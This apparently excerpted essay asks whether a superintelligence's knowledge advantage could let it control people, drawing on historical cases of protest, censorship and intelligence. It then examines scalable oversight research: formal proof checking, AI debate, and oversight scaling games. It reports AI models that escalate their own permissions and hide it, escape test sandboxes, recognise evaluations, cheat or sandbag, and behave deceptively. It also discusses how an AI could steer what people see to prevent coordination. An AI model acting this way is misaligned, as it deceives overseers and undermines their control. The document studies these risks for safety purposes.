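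Communist governments also had some honest information. A youth research institute in Leipzig recorded that young people's attachment to socialism fell sharply in the late 1980s. In Czechoslovakia, every issue of the government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that researchers must not show it even to friends. The government evidently saw a danger in letting people learn what everyone else thought.

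### How one person can start a cascade

Knowing what everyone wants may not be enough to predict what they will do together. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) proposed a model in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. He illustrated it with riots, where joining is safer in a larger crowd because the police can catch a smaller share of it.

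Suppose ten people would all like to protest. One will go out alone, two will each go out once two others have, and the remaining seven are waiting for three others, four others, and so on up to nine. The first person goes out and nobody follows, because everybody else is waiting for at least two.

If one of the two people waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she joins the first protester. That makes two, which brings out the person still waiting for two. Three protesters bring out the person waiting for three, and so on until all ten are in the street. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) retells Granovetter's version with a hundred people, where one person's threshold also determines whether there is a lone protester or a crowd of a hundred.

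To foresee such a cascade, the Stasi would have had to notice a small change of mood in the right person. It would also have had to know who could see whom, since people can't follow the first protester's example if they haven't heard about it.

But Macy and Evtushenko also found reason to think that crowds are more predictable than this. In Granovetter's model, people always join as soon as their threshold is reached and never before, while real people sometimes join early or hold back. When Macy and Evtushenko added a little randomness of this kind, most of the unpredictability disappeared. With the smaller amount of randomness they used for their main results, someone who is waiting for 2% of the crowd has a 45% chance of going out when only 1% are there. One missing person therefore seldom stops the others for long, and the result depends more on how strongly people feel about the cause,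 which a well-informed power could measure.

Expectations are harder to deal with. Lohmann gives an example with ten people whose revolt succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of them, whether or not they took part. Anyone who takes part loses an amount that is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own amount. People join if the chance that their joining decides the outcome is greater than the amount they would lose.

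| What people expect of one another | Chance that each takes part | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will join | 0% | 0% |
| A few might join | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Many might join | 28% | 57% |

All three rows are stable, meaning that nobody who expects the others to behave this way has a reason to behave differently. Because the people, their grievances and the dangers are the same in each row, a spy who knew how the dangers were spread through the group would still need to know what its members expected of one another. Someone who could change those expectations could make the revolt fail without arresting anybody.

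These models are easy to simulate but hard to test, because nobody can observe a threshold directly and almost any revolution looks like a cascade afterwards. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complains that popular accounts of the Arab Spring as a Facebook revolution left out important parts of Granovetter's theory.

### What the Leipzig marches revealed

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann tested the idea against 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. She argues that the marches undermined the regime by making public how much worse it was than it claimed to be, which people had previously known only from their own experience. The marches later dwindled because they had less left to reveal.

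In her theory, a march has the most effect when it is larger than people expected. Who marches also matters. Bystanders learn little from seeing known dissidents, who would have marched anyway, but seeing a cautious neighbour suggests that discontent is widespread. This may be why the Stasi's file on 60 hard-core opponents was of so little use by October. The marchers who made the protests effective had not been open opponents until then.

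The protesters also had no headquarters to raid. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995), in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, report that no group organised the large gathering of 9 October. People knew where and when to go because the marches began at the same church on the same day each week. Churches had given environmental and peace groups a place to meet, even though church leaders had come to terms with the state (Berliner Zeitung, 2025).

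Other East Germans left the country. The Albert Einstein Institution's *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names mass emigration and the demonstrations as the two main causes of the regime's fall. Like the buyers who walk away from Akerlof's used cars, the emigrants could leave without outwitting anybody, but they needed another country to go to. People would not have one if an AI took control everywhere.

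Researchers still disagree about why individuals took the risk. Opp and colleagues surveyed 1,300 people in Leipzig in late 1990 and concluded that many had joined because they overestimated their influence. Lohmann replies that the answers cannot show whether respondents overestimated their influence, and that people who had just brought down a government might well remember feeling influential.

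### Did the regime lack information or the will to use force?

The authorities knew in advance about the march of 9 October and had thousands of police and soldiers waiting in Leipzig when about 70,000 people came. The historian Mary Elise Sarotte recounts in *The Collapse* (2014) that the local party official in charge asked Berlin what to do. Egon Krenz, one of the party's most senior men, promised to call back. By the time he did, the official had told his forces to hold back and the marchers had gone past.

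Even with better information about the marchers, Krenz would still have had to make that decision. Many foreign analysts had also seen that the communist economies were in trouble, but they expected the regimes to survive because they assumed someone would use force, as in East Germany in 1953, Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not send troops. Kuran suggests that speed mattered here too, because if events had moved more slowly, Soviet hardliners might have had time to remove Gorbachev and order the army in.

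China's government made the opposite choice that June, shooting protesters in Beijing, and is still in power. Dimitrov, in *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, counts ten communist regimes that fell between 1989 and 1991 and five that survived, including China's, and stresses how the survivors adapted their institutions. Force was probably not the only reason China's government survived, but the contrast makes it hard to blame East Germany's collapse mainly on poor intelligence.

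The historian Stephen Kotkin goes further and argues that the communist establishment brought itself down. He calls East Germany a Ponzi scheme that fell in a bank run. A review in The New York Review of Books criticises his argument as stridently revisionist. His comparison also allows the crowd a large role, since a bank run is a cascade in which customers rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so.

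Lack of information did hurt the regime. The police could have arrested 1,200 people on 4 September, but by 9 October they could have stopped the march only by risking a massacre. If the Stasi had foreseen the growth, it might have acted earlier, when the risk was lower. Better prediction could give an AI this kind of advantage.

The regime also depended on soldiers, police officers and informers who were East Germans themselves, with private opinions and relatives in the crowd. An order to shoot works only if enough of them obey, so they had thresholds too. An AI that relied on human guards would have the same weakness, but if it controlled large numbers of robots instead, 1989 would be a poor guide to the outcome.

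### Aiming at coordination itself

A government that has learned from 1989 can let people complain and concentrate on keeping them from acting together. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published evidence that China's censors do this. The researchers collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before the censors could remove them, then later checked which had disappeared.

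Chinese censors had removed about 13% of the posts. They were more likely to remove a post if it was connected with an event that might bring people together, even if the post praised the government. Harsh criticism of leaders and policies did not make removal more likely. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, for example, a rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent crowds to the shops in Zhejiang province. Censors removed posts about the salt, even though they had nothing to do with politics.

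King, Pan and Roberts then ran an experiment, reported in 2014, in which they submitted 1,200 posts of their own to 100 sites. Posts about protests and other collective action were again more likely to disappear, whichever side they took. In 2017 they estimated that the government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of these praised China or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

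The threshold example shows why this can work. If a censor hides the first protester from the woman who is waiting for one other person, she stays at home and so do the remaining eight, even though nobody has lied to them about the government or changed what they want.

Later work has complicated these findings. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued in 2019 that some of the criticism the censors tolerated was posted in response to official requests for comment. If so, the original results overstate how much unprompted criticism the government allows. In 2017 Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu reported that millions of posts about protests and strikes stayed up on Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter. They suggested that the government benefits from being able to monitor such posts, which could be used to predict most protests a day ahead.

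Censorship can also backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts showed that when China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got round the block with tools that also let them reach Facebook and Twitter. China has one of the best-resourced censorship systems in the world, but in November 2022, after a fire in Ürümqi killed at least ten people, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the country's Covid restrictions. The government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, though the protests may not have been the main reason, since the virus was already spreading and the policy was expensive.

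The Chinese case is stronger evidence for premise 3 than East Germany is against it. In China, a well-informed power has made coordination rarer for decades, with an effort it can sustain. An AI could do the same less noticeably. People notice when their posts are deleted, but an assistant that summarises the news for each of its users could leave the first protester out of every summary.

### Two battles

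Wars give a clearer test of the value of foreknowledge, because in some battles one side had read the other's plans. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers learned that Japan was about to attack a place it called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, a small American base in the Pacific. They had the base report in an uncoded message that its water plant had broken down, and soon afterwards the Japanese reported that AF was short of water.

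Admiral Chester Nimitz therefore had three aircraft carriers waiting when the Japanese fleet arrived. On 4 June his pilots fatally damaged all four Japanese carriers, and he lost one of his own. But the foreknowledge had only put his ships in the right place. Of the 41 torpedo bombers the American carriers sent, 35 did not return, and none scored a hit. One group of dive-bombers had failed to find the enemy and was running low on fuel when its leader spotted a lone Japanese destroyer and followed its course to the carriers.

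A year earlier, the British had known at least as much about the German plan to invade Crete. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the island's defence, had learned from decoded messages that paratroopers would land, roughly when, and which airfields they would try to take. He had about 40,000 troops, and Germany sent about 22,000. On the first night, a battalion commander who had lost contact with his forward companies withdrew from the hill above Maleme airfield. German transport planes began landing reinforcements there the next day, and by 1 June the Allies had lost the island.

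Historians disagree about what went wrong. Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg misread one of the decoded messages and kept too many men watching the coast for an invasion by sea. Freyberg's son maintained that his father understood the message but could not move troops in response, because that might have shown the Germans that Britain was reading their codes. An AI that wanted to hide how much it knew about people would face a similar choice, because acting on that knowledge could reveal it.

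The military historian John Keegan examined both battles in his 2003 book *Intelligence in War* and concluded that knowledge of the enemy rarely decides a war by itself. The better-informed side still has to fight, and force and luck can outweigh what it knows. Harry Hinsley, who worked at the British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park and later led the writing of the official history of British wartime intelligence, valued such knowledge more highly, estimating that codebreaking had shortened the Second World War by at least two years and perhaps by four.

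The two views are compatible, because Keegan was mainly considering single battles and Hinsley a campaign of several years. A small advantage in each of a thousand decisions can add up to a large one. The argument from knowledge fits Hinsley's case better, since an AI would be using what it knew every day. But the sides in both cases had fairly similar weapons, so neither case shows how much knowledge would help a side that could already win by force, or one that had no force at all.

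### Cortés and his allies

Writers on AI risk often mention Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had destroyed the Aztec Empire by 1521. In *The Conquest of America*, the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov argued that Cortés won largely because he was better at gathering information and at reading and manipulating the people he met. This resembles the argument that a superintelligence could control humans because it knows more. The historian Inga Clendinnen rejected Todorov's account in 1991, partly because much of the evidence for Cortés's mastery comes from his own letters, in which he was justifying himself to the king of Spain.

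Historians now give much of the credit for the Spanish defeat of the Aztecs to the Spaniards' local allies. Matthew Restall emphasises that the Spaniards were a small minority of the army that besieged the Aztec capital. Most of the soldiers came from Tlaxcala and other cities with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Smallpox had also killed much of the capital's population before the siege.

Cortés knew less about Mexico than its people did. He learned about their divisions from them, with the help of Malintzin, an enslaved woman who interpreted for him. He was then able to join an existing conflict and win, which is the danger Christiano sees in an AI that recruits human allies. Cortés's Tlaxcalan allies thought they were using the Spaniards, and for a few years they may have been. The case is a warning about divided societies more than about knowledge.

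### Whether AIs would coordinate better

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts puts cooperation at the centre of her reply to the usual case for AI takeover. She disputes the idea that humans dominate other animals because each human is so intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from knowledge that other people have accumulated and from systems, such as banks and the internet, that let strangers work together.

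If Grace is right, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would not necessarily be stronger than humanity. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. An AI's power would also depend on what people allowed it to do, such as own property, earn money or hold office. Grace notes that corporations already have goals of their own and can do far more than any individual, yet people have so far kept them more or less under control.

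Her argument is about systems only somewhat more capable than the best humans. She acknowledges its main weakness, that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with one another. They might miss some knowledge that people pick up by living in a society, such as the shipper's knowledge Hayek described, but she expects AIs to be able to learn much of that too.

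There are good reasons to expect AIs to coordinate well. Ten thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and probably similar goals, and they can exchange a long report in a second. The ten protesters got stuck because each was unsure what the others would do. Identical copies could largely avoid that problem, since each could predict the others' actions from what it would do itself.

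But copies might share a weakness, so people who caught one would know how to catch the others. Different companies' AIs may have conflicting goals. And if AIs recognise one another as allies only by some signal, people who discover the signal could imitate it, much as the Stasi planted informers among dissidents.

People have recently coordinated against some AI developers' wishes. Several large technology companies lobbied for a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The vote shows that lobbying by rich companies can fail, but it is very weak evidence that people could coordinate against a superintelligence, because the companies argued their case openly and could not read senators' private conversations or pose as thousands of their constituents.

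The historical cases are similarly limited because everyone in them was human. Mielke's officers thought at about the same speed as the dissidents they watched, and they grew tired, quarrelled and feared for their careers. The dissidents could guess how an officer would reason because they would have reasoned in much the same way. People might not be able to guess a superintelligence's next step, and it would not have to wait for a leader such as Krenz to return a call before acting.

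The people who marched in Leipzig in 1989 could see the size of the crowd without relying on the government. People who learn about each other mainly through screens may be worse off in this respect, because they depend on whoever controls what the screens show. If an AI controlled that, they would need other ways to find out how many of them wanted it stopped, such as meeting in person or counting paper ballots by hand.

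## Tests of oversight by people who know less than the AI

People who can act together still have to know when to act. An AI may give them a drug design, a software update or a plan for the power grid, and they have to accept or refuse it while knowing less about the subject than the AI does. Methods that let a weaker judge check a stronger system's work are called scalable oversight, an idea that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. If such methods keep working as AI improves, people can do without some of the knowledge they lack, and premise 4 becomes doubtful.

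### A proof that nobody had to trust

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He wrote that the company's model Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also quotes him as saying that he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Mathematicians certified the proof the next day, although it is 17 million lines long and would take about 600 days to read at a line a second for eight hours a day.

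They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language for writing out every step of an argument. A program called a kernel applies fixed rules to check that each step follows from earlier ones, which requires no understanding of the theorem. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland also ran the proof through independently developed checkers. One accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in about three, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese report.

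The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean, published a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis matches what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Every step of the proof is valid.

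Computers can check everything on this list except the meaning of the statement, which people have to read and understand. In this case they had done so in advance. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that they had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. This was more than a year before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have substituted an easier statement.

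The certification did not depend on Claude being honest. The communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original could not have affected, and two of the checkers come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. An AI would have had to get a false theorem past several programs written by different people in different programming languages, and knowing human psychology would not have helped it do so.

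### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose somebody wants two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. If they try dividing by each prime number in turn, they find the first that works, 83, on the 23rd division. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For longer numbers, this kind of search gets harder much faster than the check does.

Proofs are also easier to check than to find. If a mathematician can take any of ten steps at each of 20 stages, there are 10²⁰ sequences to search, but anyone given the right one has only 20 steps to check. So even if a system is far better than people at finding answers, people using a simple program can still recognise a correct one.

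Mathematicians needed this kind of help before AI could write long proofs. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, asked people who work on computer-checked mathematics to verify one of his proofs, because nobody else knew the field well enough. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, they confirmed it after half a year. In the same article, the mathematician Floris van Doorn says that translating a one-page textbook proof into code can take days or weeks. AI can now do much of that work, so this form of oversight takes less human work as AI gets more capable.

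### Questions that a checker cannot settle

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Suppose an AI proves that the software in a hospital's drug pump never delivers more than 10 millilitres an hour. If 10 millilitres would kill a child, somebody chose the wrong statement to prove, and a proof checker can't detect that mistake even if the proof is flawless.

Even in mathematics, code that compiles can fall short of a proof. Axioms are statements that a proof assumes, and anyone who assumes enough can prove anything. The Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* records an earlier claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. The claimant conceded that the first version had been more like a sketch, and said the new one had removed all "axioms" and placeholders. Sutherland confirmed that Alpöge's proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

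Many of the most important questions have no formal statement. Nobody can formalize in Lean the question of whether a treaty is wise or an adviser is loyal. An AI could offer to translate such a question into formal terms, but checking the translation would require some of the knowledge people were trying to do without.

Formal proof can still protect part of a system. For example, it could show that an off switch's software will stop a machine when two officials press the button, but it couldn't rule out the AI talking the officials out of pressing it.

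### Setting one AI against another

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions that nobody can formalise. Two AIs argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and each tries to win. The hope is that an AI will find the flaw in its opponent's argument even if the judge could not have found it alone.

Debate can, in principle, let a judge check a huge argument. Suppose one step in a million-step argument is wrong. The AI defending the argument divides it into ten parts, and its opponent points to the part with the error. They divide that part into ten, and so on. After six rounds, the judge has only one step to check. This works only if the opponent can locate the error and tries to expose it.

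The best-known test with human judges, now mainly of historical interest, is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Language models debated two possible answers to a question about a long story. Only the models had read the story, but a tool confirmed which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with a debate, a 70% reduction in errors.

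Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. A more persuasive AI arguing alone can lead someone further from the truth, but in a debate an equally persuasive opponent can answer it. LeCun relies on the same effect when he replies to premise 4 that everyone will have an AI assistant as smart as the one trying to persuade them.

However, the judges' only disadvantage was that they had not read the story, which anyone could do in an hour. People facing a superintelligence could have every document it has and still not follow its reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both kinds of gap in 2024, using weaker AI models as judges. Debate worked better than asking the judge directly when the judge was missing a text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same material and was only less able.

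Later tests with people have also had mixed results. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about Covid-19, on which many already had strong opinions. The judges were about 10% more accurate after hearing two AIs argue than after hearing one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple methods for people to check answers from a model they knew was usually, but not always, right. The methods gave no overall advantage. When people researched the answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

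The same paper reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and concluded that its human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Max Tegmark's group at MIT tried to measure how quickly oversight fails. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess:

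Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the scores of the Houdini and the Guard in that game. If the scores are equal, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one time in 11, and one that is 800 behind wins one time in 101.

A model's score in a particular game can differ from its general ability, which Engels and colleagues measured by ratings based on people's votes between chatbots. They fitted a line to show how much each extra point of general ability raises a model's score as Guard or Houdini. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead of the Guard in general ability.

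| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate appears to work far better than the other three games, but a judge could score 50% in it by guessing, and the others are much harder to win that way. The estimates for all four games fall further as the gap widens.

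These estimates already assume that people use intermediate overseers where this helps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If each of four checks succeeds 90% of the time, all four succeed only 66% of the time.

The games also differed in who benefited from greater ability. In most of the debates, a more capable judge did better, while more capable debaters gained nothing, since each faced an equally capable opponent. With the faulty programs, ability helped the attacker more than the defender. The stronger attackers' faults were more likely to work, but they were no better hidden. People can therefore improve their chances by choosing forms of oversight in which greater ability helps the judge more than the deceiver.

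Engels and colleagues extend the calculation to repeated risks. If oversight has a probability p of failing irreversibly with each new generation of AI, the chance of still having control after n generations is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, that chance falls below half after seven generations, which would take seven years at one generation a year, or three and a half at two. Nobody knows the true value of p, and the Guards and Houdinis were models from 2025 or earlier following instructions in simplified games, not AIs actually trying to escape. The figures are better evidence that wide gaps are dangerous than they are evidence of how wide a gap people could manage.

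### Five reviewers

Several reviewers are harder to persuade than one if they judge independently. Suppose an AI seeks access to a power grid and has a 48% chance of persuading each of five reviewers, which is the share of a policy's opponents who came to support it after talking to an AI in Hackenburg's debating experiments. If the reviewers judge independently, the chance that it persuades all five is 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%. If they all rely on the same source and the AI controls it, that chance can be as high as 48%, because the AI may persuade either all of them or none.

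| Rule for approval | AI succeeds if reviewers are independent | AI succeeds if one source decides for all |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 2.5% | 48% |
| Three of the five must agree | 46% | 48% |
| Any one can approve | 96% | 48% |

The voting rule matters as much as the number of reviewers. A majority vote gives almost no protection here, because each reviewer's accuracy is close to chance. Requiring only one reviewer's approval from the group is worse than having a single reviewer.

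If the reviewers rely on one source for even a tenth of their decisions and judge independently the rest of the time, the AI's chance of approval under the strictest rule rises from 2.5% to about 7%. The AI can also improve its chances by trying again. At 2.5% per attempt, with a new panel each time, 27 attempts would give it an even chance of at least one approval. A sensible panel would use different sources, record each verdict before the members talk to one another and limit repeat applications. The people who certified the Riemann proof took a similar precaution by using separately written checkers.

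### What developers can do to a model

Developers can run the same test on a model many times, with no memory of earlier runs, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. This lets developers find rare faults. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, one test will probably miss this, but the chance that 300 tests all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Developers can also record what their models write. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reported four cases in which Claude had got into outside companies' systems during tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search overlooked a set of transcripts containing the fourth, so the company widened it to about 481 million. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the wider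 search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

This is a large information advantage over the AI. But the records were useful only once somebody looked in the right place, and there were far too many for people to read. Anthropic needed an AI to review them, and if that AI had the same blind spots as the ones it was reviewing, its review would not be an independent check.

### How weaker players beat superhuman Go programs

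In the board game Go, a weaker player has beaten a stronger one because it knew more about its opponent. KataGo, a leading Go program, plays better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, reports that a program trained to find KataGo's weaknesses won more than 97% of its games against it, although human amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

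In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and loses a large part of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned the trick and used it in 2023 to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

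KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different neural network design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against them.

These results are good evidence that greater ability does not always win. Amateurs beat a superhuman Go program, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to lose to a superintelligence as they lose to a chess program. The amateurs needed a lot of help, however. The original attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its defeats, and it could lose many games before finding a weakness. People may get only one serious conflict with a superintelligence, so they would have to find its weaknesses beforehand, while it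 was still being tested.

Blind spots can help the AI as well as the people overseeing it. An AI monitor will probably have some, and a stronger AI might find them. The stronger AI could also look for people's blind spots by practising on a model of human behaviour, as the AI adversary in Dezfouli's experiments did. But that model would only approximate a person, whereas KataGo's attackers could practise against the program itself.

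### Reading what goes on inside

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it works, which is called interpretability. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The model added code to give itself a permission it should not have had, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Researchers found internal activity that they associate with "concealment" and "strategic manipulation". They also used a tool that translates internal activity into words, and its output for the removal included the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

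In this case, the model's actions were already suspicious, so the researchers had some idea what to look for and could check whether the reading made sense. A plan that had not yet led to any action would be harder to find. The translation could also be wrong, and an auditor who cannot understand the internal activity directly has to trust the tool. Researchers can currently read particular concepts in a model at particular moments, which is much less than a full account of what it knows or intends.

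A simpler method is to read the notes that many models write while working through a problem. These are useful only if the model cannot easily tailor them to the reader. Researchers at OpenAI and several universities told 13 models to change how they wrote their notes, for example by avoiding certain words, while still solving the problem. The models succeeded only 0.1% to 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* (March 2026), so the notes were a fairly good check on those models.

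That may not last. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but its *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many techniques as poorly understood.

### Models that recognise tests

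Running a model thousands of times shows developers how it will behave only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, puts that in doubt. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its notes that the evaluators were reading those notes. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also often tell when they are being tested.

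To see how much this could matter, suppose developers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always passes their test, while a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

Now suppose a dangerous model recognises the test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It passes 96.8% of the time, and a pass lowers the developers' estimate that it is dangerous only from 10% to 9.7%. Running the test a thousand times helps much less than it should, since the model can behave well on nearly every run.

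That is close to the worst case. AISI's 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test, and a model can consider it without being sure or acting any differently. Developers need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task on which they had often cheated, sometimes adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but hardly changed that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, an obvious test would make Fable 5.2 look more honest than a less obvious one would, because the model would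 cheat about a fifth as often.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether the models respected warnings they came across while working. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

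This seems to be because the models often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. When Hsu and Arnesen told a model only that it was in a test, its behaviour did not change significantly, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

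The most important factor may therefore be whether a model knows what its examiners want, which is knowledge of the contest. Today's models often get this wrong, but a superintelligence presumably would not. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that a model could also use such knowledge to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous abilities, so that people would release it or watch it less closely.

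Interpretability can help here by revealing when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked an awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe than it is.

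The usual remedy is to make tests more realistic, but OpenAI says each generation of models gets better at spotting tests, so a setting that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Developers could also make real opportunities for sabotage look like tests. In the OpenAI study, models mentioned in their notes that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. If an AI would lose ten times as much by being caught as it would gain from successful sabotage, as in the earlier example of random inspections, it should expect to lose by trying whenever it thinks the chance of a test is above one in eleven. Developers can therefore benefit from an AI's suspicion that it is being tested, provided it can't be sure either way and they would recognise the sabotage.

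### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

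The tests therefore still caught something, and the company acted on it at a commercial cost. A failure is usually more informative than a pass, because a model that wanted to look safe would have no reason to fail. Hsu and Arnesen's results show that a model may also fail because it has misunderstood the test, but even then, waiting is seldom dangerous.

A developer whose model fails a test will change it and test it again, and some changes may only make the model better at recognising tests. Suppose one change in ten makes a model safe, one in ten teaches it to behave well only when it suspects a test, and the rest do nothing. Half the models that then pass would be unsafe, and developers could not tell from the test which ones. They would need another kind of evidence, such as measurements of the model's internal activity, and they would have to keep it out of training so that the model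 did not learn to pass that check too.
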